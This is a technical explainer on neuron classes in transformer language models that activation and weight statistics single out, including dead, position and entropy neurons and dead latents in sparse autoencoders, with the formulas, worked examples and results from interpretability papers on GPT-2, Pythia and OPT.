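# Special neuron classes found by activation statistics in language models

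## What are these units, and which statistics pick them out?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It turns each token into long lists of numbers, and each entry in those lists is a unit whose value researchers can record. Most work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network computes from its weights and internal values, starts with what a unit means. For example, one unit takes high values on places in Canada, and another right after a comma. But some units stand out even when nobody knows what they mean. Some stay at zero over millions of tokens, while others are active on nearly all of them. Some follow a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it is. Others have large weights but little direct effect on the model's output scores, and a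 few reach values far above those around them.

Finding these units requires full access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses GPT-2 and Pythia models with a few hundred million parameters. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes models of up to 7 billion parameters, and *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) includes models of up to 66 billion from Meta's OPT family. These models are small or old by 2026 standards, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

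### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For a token such as "weather", the model looks up a vector in a table called the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small this vector has 768 entries, and GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the vector that the model carries for this token through all its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added.

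GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward block). Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head gives the current token and every earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds a mix of their contents in those proportions to the current token's stream. The MLP block works on one token's vector at a time. In its plain form it computes

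$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the residual vector after normalization, the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned weights and biases, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. OPT uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. GPT-2 uses GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$ with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, which is roughly ReLU with a rounded corner and lets slightly negative values through.

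Multiplying by $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, one for each neuron. Applying $\sigma$ to the number for neuron $i$ gives the neuron's value, $a_i$. The neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding $a_i$ times its output vector $w_{\text{out},i}$, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream.

Many newer models use a gated block instead. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced several versions, of which SwiGLU became the most familiar: *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. Without biases, the gated block is

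$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and, in SwiGLU, $\sigma$ is the Swish function, $z$ times the logistic sigmoid of $z$. A neuron in such a model has three weight vectors, as Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, set out: two that determine its value and one that it writes to the stream.

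"Active" is harder to define for a gated neuron because its value is a product of two factors. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and a GELU neuron never falls far below zero. But a gated neuron can take a large negative value when its gate is open and the other factor is negative, and it then adds a negative multiple of its output vector. Counting positive values works well for OPT but would miss these negative activations.

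Before each block processes the stream, and once more before the output, the model normalizes the vector. The two common formulas are

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma$$

Here $m(x)$ and $\text{Var}(x)$ are the mean and variance over the $d$ entries of a single token's vector, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) hypothesized that subtracting the mean is unnecessary and proposed RMSNorm, which omits that step. They reported performance comparable to layer normalization, with running times 7% to 64% lower. The LLaMA models use RMSNorm.

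Both formulas divide every coordinate by the same number, which depends on the whole vector. When a block adds a long vector to the stream, it therefore shrinks everything else in the next block's normalized input.

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last normalized vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, which has 50,257 tokens in GPT-2. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_j = e^{\ell_j}/\sum_k e^{\ell_k}$. Adding the same constant to all logits doesn't change these probabilities. Dividing all logits by the same number above one flattens the distribution, which makes the model less confident but doesn't change its ranking of the tokens.

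### Neurons, dimensions and latents

In this report, a neuron is one entry of an MLP block's hidden layer, after the activation function. Researchers use the word more loosely, sometimes even for entries of the residual stream. A dimension is one such residual-stream entry, which other authors call a channel or feature. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 dimensions and a total of 98,304 neurons across its 24 layers.

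A latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a unit in a separate network from the language model. Researchers train the SAE on recordings of a trained language model's activations, to rebuild each recorded vector from a small number of active latents. Researchers publishing on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. How often a latent is active depends on both the language model and how the SAE was trained, which is a reason to keep statistics on latents separate from statistics on neurons.

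The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes are meaningful in a way that the axes of dimensions are not. For example, if two neurons have values $(1, -1)$, ReLU gives $(1, 0)$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Because a rotated network would compute something different, training can favor aligning useful signals with individual neurons. For this reason, Voita and colleagues expect neurons to represent meaningful features more often than dimensions do.

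No activation function acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream, so the architecture gives little reason for any one of them, such as dimension 138, to be more special than a random direction. Every block takes its input through a matrix and adds its output through another, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate those matrices to match, and have the same model in different coordinates. (LayerNorm's mean subtraction and per-coordinate weights break this symmetry slightly.) Even so, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that some single dimensions do stand out, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* could not reproduce the effect in a small model trained without Adam.

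SAE latents have meaningful axes by construction, because the autoencoder applies a nonlinearity of its own to each of them.

### Two ways of sorting units

In semantic labelling, researchers look for the texts that excite a unit and try to name what those texts have in common. A common recipe is to collect the passages with the highest values and have a language model write the description; Avrahamy and colleagues use descriptions of this sort as a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues did it with tests. They inspected many neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic labels, such as "the token is in capitals" or "the token contains a digit", and measured how much of a neuron's variance each label removes:

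$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

In this formula, $v$ holds the neuron's values, $y$ marks the tokens that carry the label, $\beta$ is their share of all tokens, and $\sigma^2$ is variance. The score is 1 for a neuron whose value is 10 on every labelled token and 0 elsewhere, and about 0 when the label is unrelated to the neuron. A weakness of this method is that somebody has to think of the label first, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that they missed many interpretable neurons with their topic and context labels.

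Distributional analysis does not use labels. Researchers record how often, how strongly and how unevenly a unit is active, or they look only at its weights. This can take little compute. Voita and colleagues used only whether a neuron was on or off, and they ran their main experiments, including those on the 66-billion-parameter model, on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time.

A result from Gurnee and colleagues connects the two approaches. They took five existing GPT-2 Medium models that differ only in their random starting weights and compared each neuron with every neuron in the other models over 100 million tokens. In one of the five models, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had a close counterpart in the other models, by a threshold the researchers acknowledge is arbitrary. These "universal" neurons usually had a clear interpretation, along with large weights, low activation frequency,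 and high skew and kurtosis. Most of the remaining neurons had skew and kurtosis close to those of a Gaussian distribution. At least in models this small, statistics can therefore help identify neurons worth labeling, but working out what each neuron represents requires further analysis.

### The statistics

*Activation frequency* is the share of tokens on which a unit's value is above zero. (Gurnee and colleagues call this "activation sparsity", so in their paper a neuron with high sparsity fires often.) A unit with a frequency of zero on a large corpus is dead, and a unit with a frequency near one is dense. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the neurons that fired very often were mostly in the first quarter of the network. Activation frequency depends on the corpus. Voita and colleagues used over 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles,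 mathematics, code, law and medicine, but acknowledge that a neuron that never fired may correspond to a pattern too rare to appear in their data. To identify position neurons, they also use the mutual information between whether a neuron is active and the token's position in the text.

*Skew* and *kurtosis* describe the shape of a distribution. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{a-\mu}{s}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{a-\mu}{s}\right)^4\right]$$

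Skew is positive when the long tail lies on the high side and negative when it lies on the low side. Kurtosis grows with the weight of the tails on either side. A Gaussian has skew 0 and kurtosis 3. (Some software subtracts the 3 and reports "excess" kurtosis.)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is $0.01 \times 100 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$, so its standard deviation is about 0.995. Its activation is $9.9/0.995 \approx 9.95$ standard deviations above the mean on the active tokens and about 0.1 below it on the others. The skew is the average cube of these deviations, which is about $0.01 \times 9.95^3 \approx 9.85$ because the inactive tokens contribute almost nothing. The kurtosis is the average fourth power, about $0.01 \times 9.95^4 \approx 98$.

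If the example neuron's activation is instead 1,000 on the same 1% of tokens, its skew and kurtosis don't change, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. These two measures therefore cannot pick out a unit whose only unusual feature is large activations. If the neuron is on for 99% of tokens and off for 1%, the kurtosis is still 98 and the skew only changes sign. A dead neuron has no skew or kurtosis, because its standard deviation is zero.

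Skew and kurtosis also depend on whether they are measured before or after the activation function. Gurnee and colleagues measured them before. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so when its input is a zero-mean Gaussian, its output has a skew of about 1.6 and a kurtosis of about 5.4. Comparing post-activation measurements with the Gaussian values of 0 and 3 would therefore make every neuron look special.

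Kurtosis causes further confusion because researchers compute it over different collections of numbers. For a neuron, they usually compute it over that neuron's activations on many tokens. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah instead compute it over the coordinates of one token's residual vector, then average across tokens. If no axis is special, the coordinates should look like draws from a Gaussian and the kurtosis should be 3. Their model had far higher values in most layers, and when they rotated the same vectors at random, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. This test describes the coordinate system as a whole. To pick out individual outlier dimensions, they counted any value with magnitude above 6, and found that the number of affected dimensions grew through the network.

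The remaining statistics can be computed from the weights alone, without any text. The *weight norm* is the length of a neuron's weight vectors. Gurnee and colleagues add the squared lengths of the input and output vectors, because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, applies to this sum during training. A neuron that keeps large weights despite the penalty ought to be useful enough to the model to offset it. The weight norm is only a fair guide to interesting neurons, since most of the neurons with the largest norms that Gurnee and colleagues found fired on the token that marks the beginning of a text.

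The *variance of the logit effect* measures how selectively a neuron acts on the vocabulary. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output vector gives the amount by which the neuron pushes each token's logit, if one sets normalization aside. Stolfo and colleagues divide out the lengths of the vectors and take the variance over all tokens:

$$\text{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \text{Var}_j\left(\frac{u_j\cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\|u_j\|\,\|w_{\text{out}}\|}\right)$$

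where $u_j$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $j$. Low variance means that the neuron pushes all logits by about the same amount, and softmax cancels a uniform push. The shape of this distribution is informative too. A neuron that raises a small, coherent set of tokens and leaves the rest alone has high kurtosis over the vocabulary with positive skew, and one that lowers such a set has high kurtosis with negative skew. Avrahamy and colleagues tested the link on neurons that earlier work had tied to specific concepts in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median concept neuron had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in the former model and 95% in the latter.

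Entropy neurons, which change how spread out the model's predictions are, were found through their weights. Gurnee and colleagues examined a list of large-norm neurons in a GPT-2 Medium model and found that the 15th, in the final layer, had the lowest logit variance of any neuron in the model. They were puzzled that a neuron with such large weights had almost no visible effect on the output, so they then varied its activation to see what it did. "Activation statistics" is thus a loose name for the whole family of methods, which also includes analysis of weights.

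Before comparing weights, both groups merge the learned scale of each normalization step into the matrix that follows it and subtract the averages that normalization or softmax would remove anyway. Activation and weight statistics vary with depth, so Gurnee and colleagues rank each neuron against others in its layer.

### Ablation, total effect and direct effect

Researchers test whether a model depends on a unit by overwriting the unit's activation and measuring how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference corpus. The two are nearly equivalent for a neuron that has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, because its average is 0.1. They differ greatly for a dense neuron whose activation stays between 9 and 11. Zero ablation removes a nearly constant contribution that later layers received on every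 token during training, so the resulting damage may be a poor measure of the information the neuron carries. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only the variation around it. With either method, the output can stay much the same if another neuron duplicates the ablated one, even when the model uses the information they carry.

For a neuron in the last layer, mean ablation is a one-line calculation, because only normalization and unembedding come after it:

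$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar a_i - a_i)\,w_{\text{out},i}$$

Here $x$ is the final residual vector and $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's average activation. For a neuron in an earlier layer, one has to rerun all later layers. The intervention can also be narrower. To test whether a neuron steers a particular attention head, Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input and left the rest of the model unchanged.

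Stolfo and colleagues define a neuron's *total effect* as the average absolute change in the model's loss when they mean-ablate the neuron and let everything downstream adjust. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Part of this change occurs because ablating the neuron alters the number by which LayerNorm divides the residual stream. To measure the *direct effect*, they repeat the ablation but hold that number at its original value.

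A made-up case with two tokens shows how much the total and direct effects can differ. Suppose a neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, which makes the denominator 1.5 times as large. With the neuron in place, the logits are 2.67 and 1.33, and the first token, which is correct, gets a probability of 79%. Ablating the neuron raises the logits to 4 and 2 and the probability to 88%. The loss falls from 0.23 to 0.13, so the total effect is about 0.11. If the denominator is held fixed, the ablation doesn't change the loss, so the direct effect is zero.

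Stolfo and colleagues found no significant difference between total effect (TE) and direct effect (DE) in a sample of 100 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 Small, so a large gap between the two is distinctive by itself. They write the gap as $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$, the fraction of a neuron's effect that passes through normalization. The direct effect depends on what is held fixed. To find token-frequency neurons, they let normalization vary and held fixed the part of the logits that follows overall token frequencies, so one neuron can have two different direct effects in the same paper.

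The table lists the main classes. The layers it gives for neurons come from GPT-2, Pythia and OPT. Stolfo and colleagues searched only the final layer for entropy and token-frequency neurons.

| Class | Kind of unit | Selecting statistic | Typical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead neuron | MLP neuron | Activation frequency of zero on a large corpus | First half of the network |
| Dense neuron | MLP neuron | Activation frequency near one | First quarter |
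| Position neuron | MLP neuron | High mutual information between activation and position | First few layers |
| Entropy neuron | MLP neuron | Large weight norm with low variance of the logit effect | Final layer |
| Token-frequency neuron | MLP neuron | Large share of the ablation effect along the token-frequency direction | Final layer |
| Dense latent | SAE latent | Activation frequency far above that of other latents | Any layer with an autoencoder |
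| Outlier dimension | Residual-stream dimension | Extreme absolute values on most inputs | More of them with depth |
| Massive activation | Single value in a residual-stream dimension | Absolute value roughly 1,000 or more times the median absolute value in the same layer's residual stream, on a few tokens | Varies by model |

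## Why do some neurons never fire?

Meta's OPT models contain many dead neurons. Voita and colleagues tested models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero across more than 20 million tokens. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons also fired less often.

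Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have more neurons than they need. These layers mostly detect shallow patterns, such as particular words, which are few enough that a wide layer can have a separate neuron for many of them and still have neurons left over. Later layers handle finer differences in meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so each neuron has to serve several purposes. This would also explain why larger models have more neurons that never fire, since they have more neurons per layer for the same number of words.

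### What the live neurons in early layers detect

Many live neurons in the first half of the network respond to only a few tokens. Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if it fires at least 95% of the time that one of up to five tokens appears, and if those tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. They exclude the token that marks the start of a text because it triggers so many neurons. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. In a larger group that comes close to the definition, one to five tokens account for nearly all of a neuron's activations.

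The tokens that trigger one detector are usually variants of the same word. For example, one neuron fires on "weather" and "Weather", with or without a space in front. Different layers mostly detect different tokens. No layer of the largest model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. Voita and colleagues found the same pattern for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The number of three-token sequences with a detector jumps at 30 billion parameters.

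Voita and colleagues compared each detector's output vector with the vocabulary to see what the detector does. The "weather" neuron raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. Removing the current token is useful because the residual stream starts out holding that token and has to end up holding a prediction of the next one. However, this evidence comes from the direction of the output vectors, and Voita and colleagues didn't ablate the detectors to check whether the current token then persists into later layers.

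*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes similar neurons in gated models. These "depletion" neurons remove from the residual stream the same direction that opens their gate. They are defined by their weights alone, so they need not respond to any particular word.

### How dead is a dead neuron?

A neuron that never fired on 20 million tokens may still fire on something else. If it fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no activations in $N$ tokens is

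$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A neuron that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens has about a 5% chance of staying silent across $N$ tokens when $p \approx 3/N$. If a neuron never fires in 20 million tokens, its firing rate is therefore below about 1.5 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. OPT's training data had about 180 billion tokens, so a neuron just below that limit could have fired about 27,000 times during training, which could be enough to learn a rare name.

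The true limit is looser than the formula gives, because tokens are not independent. A rare surname might appear twenty times in one document and not at all in the next thousand documents, so 20 million tokens of real text contain fewer separate chances to see it than 20 million independent tokens would.

Voita and colleagues argue that dead neurons of this kind would support their explanation, because a detector of a very rare pattern is still dedicated to one pattern. But the explanation is then hard to test with firing counts, since it fits both useless neurons and very specialized ones. Other neurons looked nearly dead at first because they fired only at the first few positions of a text.

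Ablation on the same text can't answer the question either, because a ReLU neuron that is off adds nothing to the residual stream, so setting its activation to zero changes nothing. A useful test needs new text or further training.

### How training switches neurons off

The usual explanation for neuron death is that an unlucky update pushes a neuron's pre-activation below zero on every input, and it gets stuck there because ReLU has zero slope for negative values. As *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) explains, a neuron that outputs zero on the whole training set sends no gradient to its incoming weights, so training has no direct way to bring it back.

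The evidence from transformers only partly fits this account. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer and counted the neurons that fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. In the first layer, 97% of neurons fired in the first batch of training, but only 13% did by the end. In the last layer, the share rose from 88% to 96%. Some neurons that were silent at first started firing later, which is possible because changes in the embeddings and attention blocks alter an MLP's inputs. Few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps, although the learning rate peaked in that period. If large random updates were the main cause, one would expect many neurons to die then.

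Wild and Anderson also tested removing silent neurons. At step 50,000 of 1 million, they found the neurons that were silent in one batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy was not statistically different from a normal run's. When they removed the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed.

This is good evidence that the silent neurons were dispensable as a group, but weaker evidence about individual ones. Silence on 8,192 tokens only rules out firing rates above about 1 in 2,700, so the group probably included some working detectors of rare patterns. The remaining neurons could have taken over those detectors' functions during the 950,000 training steps, and losing a few rare words would barely change average accuracy.

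Two other results from Wild and Anderson count against the idea that early layers run out of patterns to learn. First, they trained a second model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the first model had ended up using. This smaller model's first layer used 1,364 of its 7,455 neurons, or 18%, compared with 23% in the original run. It should have used nearly all of them if the original model's unused neurons had been surplus. The smaller model also performed substantially worse. Wild and Anderson speculate that only a certain fraction of randomly initialized neurons starts out somewhere useful for a given layer. Second, cutting the peak learning rate to a third raised the share of first-layer neurons used from 13% to 37%, even though the training text contained the same patterns.

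In OPT, the layers with the most dead neurons also have the live neurons that fire most rarely, as expected of word detectors. In Wild and Anderson's model, the first layer has the most silent neurons, but its live neurons fire often. Among neurons that fire at all in a 512-token sequence, the median neuron is active on 13.5% of tokens in the first layer and on less than 2% in every other layer. A shortage of patterns may well contribute to dead neurons in OPT, but these results suggest that the number of dead neurons also depends on initialization and training.

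### The exception of OPT-350M

The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and unlike in the other models, its early neurons respond to more than just a few tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because the model applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block, while the others apply it before. They do not test this explanation or propose a mechanism.

The MLP receives a normalized vector in both designs, so normalized input can't be what keeps the neurons alive. When LayerNorm comes before the block, each block only adds to the residual stream, but when it comes after, the model also rescales the whole stream, including everything earlier blocks wrote. This difference changes both what the neurons receive and how training proceeds, and Wild and Anderson's results show that a change in training alone can greatly alter how many neurons a layer uses. Testing whether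 LayerNorm placement is responsible would require training two models that differ only in that placement.

### Near-dead neurons in GELU and gated models

Most newer models don't use ReLU. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models with GELU or SiLU (also called Swish) don't produce exact zeros, even though many of their activations matter little for a given token. Anyone who counts dead neurons in these models has to choose how close to zero an activation must be to count as inactive.

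In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) call a neuron dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 across their data. For OPT, they require the activation to be exactly zero. They examined the first, middle and last blocks of each model, using prompts from five datasets for tasks such as question answering and sentiment classification. The table gives their results at 16-bit precision. Storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits hardly changed the results.

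| Model | Activation function | Dead in first block | Dead in middle block | Dead in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Phi-2 resembles OPT, so dead neurons in early layers are not unique to ReLU. The gated models have almost none, which Singh and Sajjad tentatively attribute to SiLU. But the threshold itself may account for part of the gap. If a neuron's input to the activation function is −2 on every token, ReLU outputs 0 and GELU outputs about −0.05, so the neuron counts as dead in both cases. SiLU outputs about −0.24, so the neuron counts as alive. SiLU's output is below −0.1 for all inputs between about −3.5 and −0.2. *Revealing the Parallel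 Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models* (2024) instead counts a neuron as active only when the activation function's output is above zero. Under that rule, the example neuron is inactive with all three activation functions.

For gated models, Singh and Sajjad record only the gate's output, not its product with the other factor, so a neuron they count as alive may still contribute nothing. Their figures therefore don't establish that gated models use nearly all their neurons.

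A gated model can have exact zeros if its gate uses ReLU. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained such models with an L1 penalty, which adds the average absolute activation to the training loss and so pushes activations toward zero. They called a neuron dead if it stayed at zero for a whole training step of about 1 million tokens. With the penalty they recommend, over 30% of the neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model were dead, and most of these died within about the first 1,000 steps. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% for one trained without the penalty.

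To prevent dead neurons, Cetin and colleagues then moved each dead neuron's gate weights a tenth of the way towards fresh random values after every training step. This almost eliminated dead neurons. Accuracy rose to 46.6%, a gain small enough to be noise, and the loss on text stayed about the same (2.298 rather than 2.297). At this size and with this amount of training, leaving a third of the neurons unused seems to have done little harm to the model's performance.

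### Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

Latents in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also be dead, but this is a fault in the autoencoder's training and doesn't mean the language model has dead neurons. Many SAEs keep only the $k$ most active latents for each input and set the others to zero. A latent that never makes the top $k$ has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient and doesn't improve.

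The number of dead latents can vary widely even when the recorded vectors stay the same. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports on SAEs with 9,216 latents trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. About 29% of the latents were dead with $k = 64$, 14% with $k = 128$ and 4% with $k = 256$.

One remedy is resampling, which gives dead latents new weights. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a version that draws a random input for each dead latent and computes the part of that input the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It then points the latent's input and output weights in the direction of this error, so that the latent can help reduce it.

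Another remedy is an auxiliary loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) flags a latent as dead after it has been silent for, typically, 10 million tokens. If $x$ is the recorded vector and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, the error is $e = x - \hat{x}$. A group of dead latents, usually 512, produces its own estimate $\hat{e}$ of this error, and the full training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

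with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. The extra term gives the dead latents a gradient and adds about 10% to the computing cost. In *Explanations that Transfer*, it cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 with $k = 64$ and from 1,296 to 184 with $k = 128$, although the results varied widely over three training runs.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that if the auxiliary step uses ReLU, latents with negative inputs still output zero and get no gradient. Replacing ReLU with a leaky version, which lets a small negative signal through, restored the gradient in a synthetic test.

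As with neurons, the number of latents counted as dead depends on how many tokens are checked. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens, because counting over a single batch often marks latents for rare features as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on synthetic data, found that dead latents became more common when only about 15 latents were active per input, even with an auxiliary loss. Those latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to show up in the test window. The paper interprets this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

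## Which neurons respond to a token's position rather than its content?

After noticing that some OPT neurons fire only at the first few positions of a text, Voita and colleagues searched all the OPT models for position neurons, whose firing depends mainly on a token's position. OPT adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so even the first MLP block receives information about position.

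### The mutual-information test

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two quantities are whether the neuron is active and the position of the token. Voita and colleagues ran the models on texts of exactly $T = 2{,}048$ tokens, so every position occurs equally often. If $f_t$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $t$, and $f$ is its activation frequency over all positions, the mutual information is

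$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t\ln\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\ln\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

with $0 \ln 0$ counted as zero. A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores 0. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as positional if it scores above 0.05.

Suppose a neuron is active on the first 512 positions of every text and never afterwards, so $f = 0.25$. Each of the first 512 positions contributes $\ln(1/0.25) \approx 1.386$, and each later position contributes $\ln(1/0.75) \approx 0.288$. The average is $0.25 \times 1.386 + 0.75 \times 0.288 \approx 0.56$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), far above the threshold.

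Now suppose a neuron is active 30% of the time in the first half of the text and 20% of the time in the second half. Its overall frequency is also 0.25, but positions in the first half contribute about 0.0064 each and those in the second half about 0.0070. The score is about 0.007, so the neuron fails the test. Its firing depends partly on position but mostly on something else.

The test can miss neurons that depend only on position. If a neuron always fires on the same set of positions, and these make up a fraction $f$ of all positions, its score is $-f\ln f-(1-f)\ln(1-f)$, which is small when the set is small. A neuron that fires on exactly the first 17 positions scores 0.048 and just fails, although neurons of this kind prompted the search. A neuron that is always active but has higher values later in the text scores zero, because the test doesn't measure how strongly a neuron fires.

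A neuron that responds to content can also be mistaken for one that responds to position. Texts often open with a title or a list of imported code libraries, so a neuron that detects these would fire more often at early positions. Voita and colleagues reduced this risk by using Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. If a neuron switches on and off at the same positions in all three, content probably doesn't explain the pattern.

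### Patterns of firing

Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons that passed the test by plotting activation frequency against position.

| Pattern | Activation frequency across positions |
|---|---|
| Oscillating | Rises and falls repeatedly, in the clearest cases between 0% and 100% |
| Two-sided | Reaches both 0% and 100%, usually with one switch at a particular position |
| One-sided | Stays at 0% or at 100% over some range, but never reaches the other extreme |
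| Other | Varies strongly with position but has no range at 0% or 100% |

Each pattern has strong and weak versions. For the first three, a strong neuron's activation frequency is exactly 0% or 100% in the relevant ranges, while a weak neuron's is only close to those values. A strong oscillating neuron therefore indicates whether a token is in a certain set of positions, but not which token it is.

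The second layer of OPT-125M has ten strong oscillating neurons. Their active ranges look much the same, except that each is shifted along the text by a different amount. The shifts are evenly spaced, so together the neurons cover all 2,048 positions.

A simplified example with two neurons shows why shifted ranges are useful. Suppose neuron A is active on positions 1–200 and 401–600, and neuron B on 101–300 and 501–700. In the first 400 positions, A alone is active on 1–100, both are active on 101–200, B alone is active on 201–300, and neither is active on 301–400. The pair narrows the position down to a block of 100, but the same combinations recur in the next 400 positions. A two-sided neuron that switches on at position 401 would distinguish the first 400 positions from the next 400. The smaller OPT models have many two-sided neurons alongside the oscillating ones, and Voita and colleagues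 conclude that these models can determine a token's absolute position quite accurately. They base this conclusion on the firing patterns, which don't establish that later layers use the neurons in this way.

### Larger models have no oscillating neurons

Oscillating neurons are the most common type of position neuron in OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. Between 13 billion and 66 billion parameters, two-sided neurons also disappear and one-sided neurons become more common. Even the 350-million-parameter model, which has no dead neurons, has position neurons.

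Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position and more on something more meaningful. This is plausible, since knowing that a token is the 1,317th in the text rarely helps to predict the next one. But the test measures only whether each individual neuron is on. A large model could spread the same information over many neurons, none of which passes the threshold. Comparing how accurately a simple classifier can recover position from small and large models would help to distinguish these explanations.

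The number of position neurons rises and falls once in roughly the first third of the network and again in the rest, where their positional patterns are weaker. The first third also contains the dead neurons and word detectors. Voita and colleagues hypothesize that the early layers use position locally to detect short patterns, while the later layers use it to handle longer contexts.

### Position neurons without positional encoding

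A transformer can learn about position without positional encodings. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters trained this way performed only slightly worse than ordinary ones, and that each token's absolute position could be estimated well from their internal vectors. The likely source of this information is the causal mask, which allows each token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Models trained to fill in missing words, which can attend in both directions, did not learn position without the encodings.

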